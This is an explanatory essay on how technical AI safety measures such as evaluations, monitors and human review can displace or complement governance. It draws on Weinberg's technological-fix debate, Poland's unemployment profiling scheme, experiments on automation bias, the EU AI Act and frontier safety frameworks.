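# When Technical AI Safety Measures Substitute for Institutional Governance

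## Technological fixes and how they can displace governance

Technical safety measures for artificial intelligence are tools and procedures that act on an AI system or test it. A developer can filter what a model writes, monitor its actions with a second program, confine it to an isolated computing environment, or run a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do and especially whether it can do something dangerous. Governance consists of rules for the people who build or use the technology, and bodies with the authority to make, apply and enforce those rules. People usually build technical measures hoping to support governance. A regulator who wants to restrict dangerous models needs a way to tell which ones are dangerous, so it seems natural to develop the test before writing the rule.

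Sometimes a company publishes its test results, or a government opens an office to run its own tests, but no law settles what must happen when a model does badly. A law may never have had a chance of passing, in which case the tests are better than nothing. Legislators may still be working on a law, with the tests helping them. Or the tests may have reduced the pressure to legislate, so that without them there would be a law by now. An outside observer sees tests and no law in all three cases, and can't tell from that alone whether the tests did good or harm.

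The debate over whether technology can substitute for rules long predates AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from one short essay published in 1966.

### Weinberg's essay

Alvin Weinberg was a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. His paper *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) describes two ways of dealing with a social problem. One is "social engineering", by which he meant using laws, moral appeals, schooling and organisation to change how people behave. The other is to find a device that makes the behaviour matter less.

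Weinberg thought a technological fix was usually easier than a social one because it takes fewer decisions. A social problem exists because many people behave in a way that society can't accept, so solving it means persuading them to give up something they want now for a later benefit. A technological problem needs far fewer people to agree. Once Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Technological success is also easier to recognise. In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, an earlier and bolder version of the talk, Weinberg (1966) observed that people can tell whether an H-bomb has gone off, but nobody quite knows when a city has had enough renewal.

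Alvin Weinberg asked whether engineers could find "Quick Technological Fixes" for social problems, and the term remained in use. A technological fix uses technology to solve or ease a social problem with little or no change in people's behaviour.

Weinberg's most startling example of a technological fix was the hydrogen bomb. Religious teachers had tried for centuries to end war by making people better, without much success. The bomb could deter war without changing human motives, because leaders already wanted to survive and would probably die in any large war they started. Weinberg admitted that the resulting peace was fragile, but he gave weapons technologists more credit for it than religious teachers.

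Weinberg used the intra-uterine device as his example of a fix that shrinks a social problem without removing it. Unlike the pill, which requires motivation every day, the device requires it only at the start. In the April lecture, he reported that the Indian government was supplying five million devices a year and hoped to reduce annual births from 20 million to 13 million, and he called the population problem "soluble". In the published essay, he softened this to "much less hopeless" and added that the device addresses only part of the problem in cultures where men measure their manliness by how many children they have.

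Another of Weinberg's examples was the water shortage in Southern California. A social engineer would tell people to use less water or to stay in the Midwest. Weinberg proposed large nuclear reactors that would distil seawater, eventually for less than ten cents per thousand gallons, which would be cheap enough for farming. People would keep their lawns and swimming pools, and nobody upstream would lose a share of their water. He expected huge plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years.

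Weinberg conceded more about the limits of technological fixes than people who use the term as an insult tend to remember. He wrote that fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. In physics, a metastable state survives a small disturbance but gives way under a larger one. In his view, the nuclear peace was metastable in the short run because whoever struck first still had a great advantage, and in the long run because rich and poor nations would eventually have to settle their differences. He granted that a fix needs social action before it can take effect, that some problems ultimately require something like the Supreme Court's desegregation ruling, and that technology would never replace social engineering. But technology could give the social engineer more options and, perhaps most of all, time.

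That claim is modest and hard to object to as it stands. But in the same essay, Weinberg responded to the instability of the nuclear peace by proposing two more technological fixes, civil defence and cheap nuclear energy. Buying time helps only if somebody uses it to work on the underlying problem, and he said little about who would do that or why they would still feel any urgency.

### Critics and defenders

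The historian Sean Johnston's account of the idea's origins, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), suggests that Weinberg never quite decided what a fix was for. It quotes letters from August 1965, after a week of riots in the Watts district of Los Angeles that followed harsh police treatment of a Black motorist. Two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science assistant, Donald Hornig, suggesting that the government might air-condition slum housing because riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. He told Hornig the aim was to make riots less likely for long enough that deeper social changes could take hold. He told the chairman of the riot inquiry that it would cost $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. By the autumn he was asking the Harvard philosopher Emmanuel Mesthene whether technology might make social science obsolete.

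The letter to Hornig presents the air conditioners as a temporary measure while reform proceeds, whereas the letter to Mesthene presents reform as unnecessary. Johnston thinks this ambiguity helped the idea last, because Weinberg could present a fix as a stopgap to one audience and as a replacement for social measures to another, and he raised his critics' objections before they could. The same ambiguity appears in AI policy whenever someone describes a test as "a first step" without saying what should follow it.

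The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer, writing about a decade after Weinberg's first speeches, did not object to polio vaccine or safer cars, but they thought he badly underestimated how far a problem like poverty depends on social structure. Weinberg replied that social fixes also have side effects, and go wrong more often because they address the underlying problem. Richard Meier, a chemist turned planner who had proposed technical solutions to social problems before Weinberg did, objected to Weinberg's plan for vast farming and industrial complexes around nuclear power stations. He argued that earlier schemes of that kind had failed because their builders neglected laws, customs, education and management. The Johnson administration did not take up the plan, which seems to support Weinberg's own point that a fix needs social action first.

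Philosophers worried more about how a fix frames the problem. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, reports the Norwegian founder of "deep ecology" Arne Naess's view that fixes favour existing ways of life and existing interests because they take those as given when defining what needs fixing. Alan Drengson added that a short-term fix can hide the source of a larger problem. Johnston is also concerned about power, because the people who choose the device define the problem, and the people who live with the device may never notice that anyone made a choice. Weinberg saw some of this danger himself. He was disconcerted that experts at the think tank RAND had shaped so much of American nuclear strategy, apparently on their own, but his remedy was a second institute of experts to compete with the first.

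"Solutionism" is the recent name for much the same habit. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized the word in *To Save Everything, Click Here* to describe treating complex social situations as neat problems with computable answers. Johnston regards consumer software as a technological fix in exactly Weinberg's sense, because an app can replace education, self-discipline or political action. Unlike air-conditioning Watts, which would have needed a budget vote, software costs almost nothing to try.

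In 1968 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni defended technological fixes against the common complaint that they treat symptoms and leave causes alone. Newberry's encyclopedia entry *Technological Fix* summarises Etzioni's example of brighter street lighting to deter crime. Critics claimed that criminals would go elsewhere. Etzioni replied that nobody had the data to show this, while everyone could see that crime on the lit street had gone down. He also wrote that society often faces a choice "between treatment of symptoms and no treatment at all".

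This is the defenders' best argument, and it weakens careless claims that a technical measure displaced a law. Anyone who makes such a claim should explain what law would otherwise have passed. Etzioni had reservations too, and warned in a short note against overselling what science and technology could do for a social world that researchers were only beginning to understand.

Etzioni and Remp (1973), in *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change*, reviewed evaluations of methadone for heroin addiction, the drug Antabuse for alcoholism, the breath analyser for road safety, and gun control for crime. At least two of these four "shortcuts" depend on governance. Gun control is a law, and a breath analyser only measures alcohol, so it makes roads safer only where a statute sets a limit and the police have the power to act on a reading. Methadone comes closest to a fix that works by itself. *Intolerable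 Normalcies*, a post on the history blog Points, recounts that Dorothy Nelkin also published a book on methadone maintenance in 1973, subtitled "A Technological Fix", and predicted a tenuous future for the treatment.

### Which problems suit a fix

In *Nature* in 2008, Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson offered three rules for predicting which problems technology can fix. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, treats the rules as an answer to the question Weinberg had left open. Sarewitz and Nelson derived them by comparing childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Both have been researched extensively, but vaccination has improved enormously while reading instruction has not.

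Their reasoning, as ASU News reported in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, goes as follows.

1. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that leads from problem to solution. A vaccine does, which is why it works even inside a health system that the two authors considered notoriously dysfunctional. A reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the school.
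2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always had opponents, but it is hard to deny for long that they prevent disease, and that agreement lets doctors, parents, insurers and regulators coordinate. No method of teaching reading has won comparable agreement.
3. Research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccination has had one for more than two centuries. Reading instruction has none.

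Where a problem fails these rules, Sarewitz and Nelson wanted governments to continue research on it but stop promising quick results. They also applied the rules to climate change. As Hill describes in the blog post *Three rules for technological fixes*, they favoured research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy, a conclusion Hill expected to cause some argument.

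A capability evaluation does rather badly on these rules because it does very little to produce safety by itself. If an evaluation shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the model remains just as dangerous until a person with authority withholds or restricts it. In this respect, an evaluation is more like the breath analyser than the vaccine. Sarewitz and Nelson noted that improvement is much harder when knowledge has to work through training, incentives, organisations or public policy, and an evaluation has to work through all of them.

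Tests of AI models only partly meet the requirement for clear criteria, because a score can be precise while experts disagree about what it means. If a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. The tests also largely lack a standardised core, since testers have to keep replacing tests that models have outgrown. Other technical measures do better because they act on the danger directly, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen or an environment that keeps a model off the internet. But somebody still has to decide who must use these measures and what happens to a company that switches them off.

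By Sarewitz and Nelson's standard, an evaluation is a poor technological fix, but it still displaces governance if legislators, voters or executives behave as if it works.

### Displacement as a comparison

A technical measure displaces governance when it makes governance weaker or less likely than it would otherwise have been. Some writers call this crowding out or substitution. A measure complements governance when it makes governance more likely or more effective. Many measures do neither, because the same law would have passed or failed without them.

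Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. The absence of a law after a test does not establish displacement, because legislators might not have passed one anyway. Displacement is also possible when a law does follow, because legislators might otherwise have passed a stricter one.

Displacement is not automatically bad. If a filter works well enough, losing a mediocre law may be a fair price for it. A little arithmetic shows when the price is too high. Let m be the amount by which the measure cuts risk, and g the amount by which governance would cut it. Let d be the drop in the chance of governance that the measure causes. Adopting the measure gains m for certain and loses, on average, d × g. So the measure does net harm when

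m < d × g

Here is an example with invented figures. Risk is 100 points if nobody does anything, and a good law would reduce it by 40, so g = 40. The measure lowers the law's chance of passing from 60% to 40%, so d = 0.2. It therefore reduces the expected protection from the law by 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, and is worth having only if it reduces risk by more than 8 points itself.

| Case | Cut from the measure | Chance of the law | Expected cut from the law | Total expected cut |
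|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | 60% | 24 | 24 |
| Measure with m = 5 | 5 | 40% | 16 | 21 |
| Measure with m = 10 | 10 | 40% | 16 | 26 |

The measure that cuts risk by 5 points works as its designers promised but still leaves everyone worse off. An engineer who checks only whether it reduces risk will find that it does and miss the harm.

The calculation adds the two effects together, but a world with both the law and the measure often won't get the full benefit of each, because they may catch the same failures. If they overlap by 6 points whenever both exist, the 10-point measure loses another 2.4 points on average (40% of 6). Its total falls to 23.6, and it now does slight harm. The law can also make the measure more effective by forcing developers to use it properly. If the pair together then cut 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, the 5-point measure gains 4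 points on average and reaches 25, which makes it worth adopting after all.

The same calculation applies when a technical measure leads to a weaker law. Suppose the chance of a law passing stays at 60%, but the law would cut risk by 30 points instead of 40. The expected loss is 6 points, which is more than the 5 points the measure removes, so overall risk again rises.

In this frame, Etzioni's defence of treating symptoms amounts to a claim that real reform was never likely. If the law had only a 5% chance, no measure can lower that chance by more than 5 percentage points, so the loss can't exceed 2 points of risk, and nearly any measure that works is worth taking. Much of the disagreement about technical measures probably comes from different estimates of this chance, since people who think strong regulation was within reach see a loss where those who think it was hopeless see only an improvement.

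Weinberg's remark about buying time should account for how long a technical measure delays a law. Suppose the measure cuts risk by 5 points every year from now on, and the law would cut it by 40 points every year it is in force. Over ten years, the measure provides a total reduction of 50 points, but 40 points are lost for each year the law is delayed. A one-year delay still leaves a net gain, but a two-year delay leaves a net loss, even if the law eventually passes and nobody ever speaks of displacement.

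Of the three quantities, m is the easiest to estimate, because engineers can run trials. The effect of a law that does not yet exist is a matter of judgment. Estimating d is harder still, because it depends on what legislators, companies and voters would have done in other circumstances. The practical way to approach d is to look for how a measure could have lowered the chance of a law.

### Five routes

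There are at least five such mechanisms. They can operate together, and each leaves a different sort of evidence.

1. People think the problem solved. A legislator who hears that experts have tested a model may reasonably move on to something else. Critics have long made this charge against the hydrogen bomb: Newberry reports their view that deterrence weakens the will to deal by diplomacy with the conflicts that lead to war. Nobody has to intend it. The evidence to look for is a fall in support for a stronger policy once people learn of the milder one, which experimenters have tried to measure.

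2. Firms forestall regulation. Here somebody does intend it. Companies adopt a voluntary measure partly so that they can tell legislators a law is unnecessary. This is political pre-emption, and it has nothing to do with the legal doctrine of the same name, under which US federal law overrides state law. Lobbying records and internal documents are the best evidence. The timing helps as well, if companies announce a measure when a bill looks likely to pass and neglect it once the bill is dead.

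3. The measure licenses an activity that officials or executives would otherwise refuse. Weinberg's desalination plants would have worked like this, since with enough seawater to distil nobody would need to limit migration to dry places or the watering of lawns. In AI, a board might approve the release of a risky model because a monitor will be watching it, when without the monitor it would have said no. The measure may well make the release safer than an unmonitored one. But the fair comparison is with no release, and the paper trail to look for is an approval that cites the measure as its reason.

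4. Money and talent go elsewhere. Weinberg wanted the government to turn its laboratories loose on social problems, and his reason was frankly that the laboratories were there: the government's most readily available apparatus was technological. Existing capacity attracts budgets. A ministry with a fixed sum to spend can hire people to test models or people to draft and enforce rules, and a specialist who could do either may find the testing better paid and more interesting. This route shows up in budgets and job advertisements. It does not apply where the money for testing is new and would not have gone to regulation in any case.

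5. The problem shrinks to what the tool measures. Weinberg noticed this and thought it an advantage. A "crisp and beautiful technological solution", he wrote, helps people to focus on the problem it solves, and he doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been on offer. The focus can also be a loss. In Newberry's example, an employer installs software to stop staff using office computers for fun, and gets no guarantee of more work, only an assurance that nobody is idle in that particular way. With AI, the question of whether a company should build a certain kind of system, and who ought to decide, can turn into the question of whether the system passed its evaluation. A law may still come of it, even a strictly enforced one, while the concerns that no test covers drop out of the debate. That makes this route the easiest to overlook,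 since anyone who checks only whether a law exists will count the measure as a success.

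## Human review of automated government decisions

Government agencies use software to help decide who gets welfare, which families a social worker should visit and which defendants should wait for trial in jail. Laws and policies often allow this only if a person, known as the "human in the loop", checks the software's output before it affects anyone.

Requiring human review can displace governance just as a technological fix can, even though it puts a person back where a machine had taken over. Like a filter or a monitor, the review is added to the system, and it can make people comfortable with software that nobody has shown to be fit for the job.

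Legislators have good reasons to like human review. They don't need to understand the algorithm or ban anything, the agency keeps its new software, and somebody remains answerable for each decision. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as now being US policymakers' default safeguard, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to new state laws. He calls the logic "intuitive and politically reassuring" but thinks it deserves much closer scrutiny.

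The public also seems to like human review. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between profiles that combined different hiring procedures. People were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a profile in which AI made suggestions and a human decided than one in which AI decided alone. A right of appeal, an opt-out and a bias audit also made a profile more attractive, but less so than human involvement, and the audit had the smallest effect. The experiment was about hiring rather than government, and it measured what people want from a procedure, not whether the human catches mistakes.

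Official descriptions of these systems can reassure people in the same way. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register of government algorithms and its entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. According to the entry, Avola decides nothing automatically and the caseworker has the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers may over-rely on a program that appears simply to apply the law, and their own managers may tell them it is neutral.

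### Green's review of 41 policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) reviews 41 such policies and sorts them into three types. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Some allow the use of an algorithm but emphasize that officials have discretion to depart from it. Others require human involvement to be "meaningful", so approving the algorithm's output without scrutiny doesn't count.

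The best-known restriction on fully automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can add a person to the process and argue that the restriction no longer applies. Policies that require meaningful human involvement are meant to close this gap, but a legal requirement alone doesn't make a review meaningful.

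Green found two flaws in these policies. The first is that people mostly can't do the checking that the policies ask of them. Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated recommendations one would not have made oneself, and to check less carefully because the machine has already given an answer. Psychologists documented it in flight tasks in the 1990s. In an earlier study, Green and Yiling Chen gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, some with a computer's risk score and some without. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

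Reviewers can also fail by ignoring a tool. The same overview cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. This pattern doesn't amount to careful checking of the recommendations.

The second flaw follows from the first. If reviewers can't catch the errors, requiring review makes a faulty system look legitimate without improving it. When critics say a tool is biased, the agency can answer that a human makes the final decision. When a decision turns out badly, the vendor can say its product only gave advice, and the blame falls on an official who had no good way to assess that advice. Green argues that human oversight policies help vendors and agencies avoid accountability in this way.

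Green instead proposes "institutional oversight", which works in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and must support any human oversight it plans with evidence that such oversight works. The public must then be able to review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm until it has approval. This moves the burden of proof to the agency, which has to make its case before any clerk sees the system. An ordinary review requirement lets the agency use the system and relies on the clerk to notice what is wrong with it.

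Green's first claim is easier to test than his second. Experimenters can plant errors in a tool's advice and count how many the reviewers catch. To show that a review requirement legitimised a bad system, one has to know what the agency would have done without the requirement, and one can't learn that from reading 41 policies.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Poland tried human review on a national scale. In 2012, when the labour ministry began planning a reform, more than 13% of the workforce was unemployed and job centres had far too few places on training and work programmes. The ministry had no direct authority over the local offices that allocated those places, but it could propose legislation and supply the offices with software.

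The scheme started in 2014 in almost 350 towns and cities. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of data about each unemployed person. Staff collected eight at registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. The rest came from an interview that sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to match each answer to a fixed list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options. The computer then calculated a score and assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for.

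| Profile | Whom it covered | Share of the unemployed | Help in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People with good qualifications who could find work soon | 2% | Limited, such as training vouchers or funds to start a business |
| II | People who lacked some skills but seemed promising | 65% | The widest range of programmes |
| III | People facing serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | 33% | Very little |

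The shares come from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. The stakes were high for the third of people in profile III, because local offices had little to offer them and tended to give up on them.

The ministry presented the computer's profile as advice, and clerks could accept or refuse it. According to early statistics reported by AlgorithmWatch, they overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases. Mostly they lacked time to think about individual decisions, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

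Human review may give little protection if clerks rarely override the computer. Suppose the computer puts 100 of 1,000 unemployed people in the wrong profile. If clerks override fewer than 1 in 100 results, they will change fewer than ten profiles. Even if every change is right, more than 90 mistakes will remain.

Staff approved almost everything the profiling tool produced, even though many of them thought poorly of it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change. The low override rate therefore does not show that staff thought the computer was nearly always right. The rate may also slightly understate their influence, because a clerk who disagreed with the likely result could choose a different option from the list during the interview. AlgorithmWatch reports that some offices did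 adjust decisions to suit the person in front of them, while in many others the computer's decision was final.

The unemployed had no right to know how the system reached its result, to challenge it or to demand human review. The clerk was the only safeguard inside the scheme, and had strong reasons to click "accept". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many unemployed people out of the programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

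Other institutions ended the scoring. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, used freedom of information law to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules, and had to go to court for some of the information. The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. It noted that the rules scored women differently from men, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. The Commissioner for Human Rights took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled that the scheme breached the constitution, on the rather formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish the scoring by December 2019.

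The case is awkward for Green in one respect, because Poland had a form of democratic approval. After a public consultation, Parliament passed the statute that created the three profiles. But the minister set out the details in a regulation, and the scoring rules became public only after Panoptykon's campaign. Nobody had to show in advance that the scores predicted anything useful or that clerks would correct bad ones. Green's first stage requires this evidence, and parliamentary approval is worth much less without it.

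### Experiments on reviewers

Polish clerks were rushed and nervous. Experiments can show whether reviewers do better without a supervisor to fear.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The researchers matched the work histories for quality and used names and club memberships to signal whether an applicant was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Each participant did four of these tasks: one with no AI, one with an unbiased simulated AI, and two with a simulated AI that favoured one racial group, moderately in one task and without exception in the other.

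Participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI was biased, they favoured the group it preferred in up to 90% of cases. They followed its recommendations whether its bias matched common racial stereotypes or ran against them, so they were not just using it to justify prejudices they already had. Under some conditions, even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were influenced by them.

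The design made it easy to follow the tool, because the applicants were equally qualified, which gave people no strong reason to reject its suggestions, and because no real job was at stake. But real shortlists often contain several good applicants, and a biased recommendation can then affect who is chosen without anyone making an obvious mistake.

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a trust game with borrowed money. Recruiters earned more if the person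 they picked had done more sums, and lenders earned more if their borrower had paid back more.

The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. They told the last group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate.

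The warning made no visible difference. Professionals followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely, choosing the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the tool's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the reverse of automation bias. The discriminatory tool still changed the results. Without a tool, the professionals leaned slightly towards women. With the fair tool that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory tool they discriminated against women and Italians.

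The 90% and the 55% are compatible because they come from quite different tasks. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had stated their own preferences before they began, so they had more to weigh against the machine's advice. Oversight depends on people rejecting bad advice more often than good advice, and these professionals did not do so.

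Frequent overriding can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer reverses 45% of its answers without regard to which are wrong. The reviewer corrects 45 mistakes but overturns 405 correct decisions, leaving 460 wrong decisions instead of 100. An override rate, whether high or low, therefore does not prove that oversight is good.

### The defence of human review

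Defenders of human review can accept nearly all of this evidence and still say it shows reviewers working under bad conditions. The Polish clerks had little time and were afraid to disagree. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, professionals said they lacked guidance on when to override a tool and never learned whether their decisions had been right. The Centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and recommends clearer guidelines, training, continuous monitoring and data that lets decision-makers see their own performance and biases.

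The best evidence that people and algorithms can work well together comes from a field trial in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in a US county where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random portion of the trial's 4,681 cases, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of ending up in foster care. Using the score was optional, and the teams kept full authority over the decision. They used it in at least 73% of decisions when it was available.

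Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families overall. The workers sent more investigators to children who were coming to harm and fewer to children in better health. They didn't simply pick the cases with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score let them spend less time searching old records and give more attention to the family's structure and to what had changed since the last report.

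The trial compared workers who had the algorithm with workers who did not. Its main result is that a good tool can help people, but the comparison does not test whether people can make up for a bad one. Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm on its own, for legal and practical reasons, but they estimated that workers with the tool would probably have outperformed it on both efficiency and equity. This estimate supports human review, though it is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

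The conditions were also unusual, because the workers had information that the algorithm lacked, knew what went into the score, and had to discuss each case with colleagues. They had only minutes per family, so ample time may matter less than having relevant information to add. But a five-person meeting costs much more than review by one clerk. Agencies often buy algorithms because they are short of staff, which also leaves nobody free to check the output properly.

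Green's proposal allows this kind of review. An agency that ran a trial like the one in child protection and published the result would have the evidence he asks for. Both sides want good reviewers, so the practical disagreement is fairly narrow. They differ over whether an agency may use the system before it has shown that its reviewers are good.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems for recruitment, lending and access to public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and watch for signs of malfunction. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. For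 systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires the organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is much better than a bare instruction to keep a human in the loop. It mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. But in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the tool influenced professionals even though they knew it might lead them to discriminate. Article 14 also does not itself require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, which is the evidence Green would demand before an agency could start using an algorithm.

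Another gap in the Act is that its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, and Poland's scoring system may well have been one of those. *TechDispatch* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), discusses flawed assumptions about human oversight and covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Its reasoning fits the Polish case well, since a busy clerk can defer to a simple points table as easily as to a neural network.

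None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and welfare, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay also covers the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and data quality, which were meant to catch problems before they reached a human overseer.

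### Human review as a licence

When human review displaces governance, it does so mainly by letting officials keep using systems they would otherwise have to give up or justify. The GDPR comes close to granting this permission in law, because it restricts decisions made "solely" by computer. This gives an agency a legal reason to add a person, but a much weaker reason to make sure that the person achieves anything.

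Poland partly fits the pattern. Because clerks had the final say, the ministry could describe the scores as advice, while the people being scored had no right to challenge them. But AlgorithmWatch mentions no official or legislator who accepted the scheme because clerks would check the results, so it remains unproven that the clerks' review displaced institutional governance.

Suppose that the clerks' power to override corrected one profile in 100, which is about the most it could have done, and that a proper right of appeal would have corrected five. By the inequality from the first section, the override then did net harm if it lowered the chance of such a right by more than 20 percentage points. That is possible, since a legislator who believed that clerks were checking every result would see less need for appeals. But the data protection authority and civil society groups had criticised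 the scheme before it began, and the ministry launched it anyway. It might well have done the same without the override, in which case the clerks' corrections were a small gain.

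## AI companies' own capability limits

The Polish clerks could overrule a computer but almost never did. Several AI companies have promised to do something harder, which is to stop their own work if a model becomes too dangerous for the safeguards they have. Each company makes this promise in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for the most capable ("frontier") models of the day. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability, and explains what the company will do when a model reaches one.

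The people who designed these frameworks hoped they would lead to regulation, while critics expected them to replace it. Since the first framework appeared in September 2023, three jurisdictions have written laws or official codes that draw on the idea, and two leading companies have had to decide what to do as their models approached the limits they had set.

### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) governed its Claude models from May 2025 to February 2026. The policy's rule on weapons is a good example of the procedure.

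1. Name a danger. Anthropic worried that a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Set a threshold. A model would cross it if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. The comparison was with what the same person could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.
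3. Test the model. Staff ran full tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested, or after six months of improvements. They tested versions without the usual safety training, because an attacker might get round it or steal the model.
4. Apply the stated safeguards. Anthropic called the required package ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level". It included layered defences against misuse and enough security to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
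5. Halt if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it promised to withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

The third step put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless its staff could show that it was safely below. Green's proposal for government agencies does the same but adds public review. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults.

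The rule has worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, programs that scan what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous material. In its announcement of a new policy, Anthropic (2026) said the framework had pushed it to build better classifiers than it otherwise would have. The company is judging itself, but the claim is plausible, since staff have a strong reason to finish a safeguard if they can't launch a product without it.

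### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It modelled the policy's safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also promised to define each level before training models that belonged to the level below, so that it would never have to write the rules for a model it already had.

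When the British government endorsed the general idea of a pause that autumn, Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that its commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which scored each model for risk before and after safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind adopted a similar framework within months.

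In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments turned the idea into an international pledge at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the main terms listed in Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a company would state when a risk becomes "intolerable" and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

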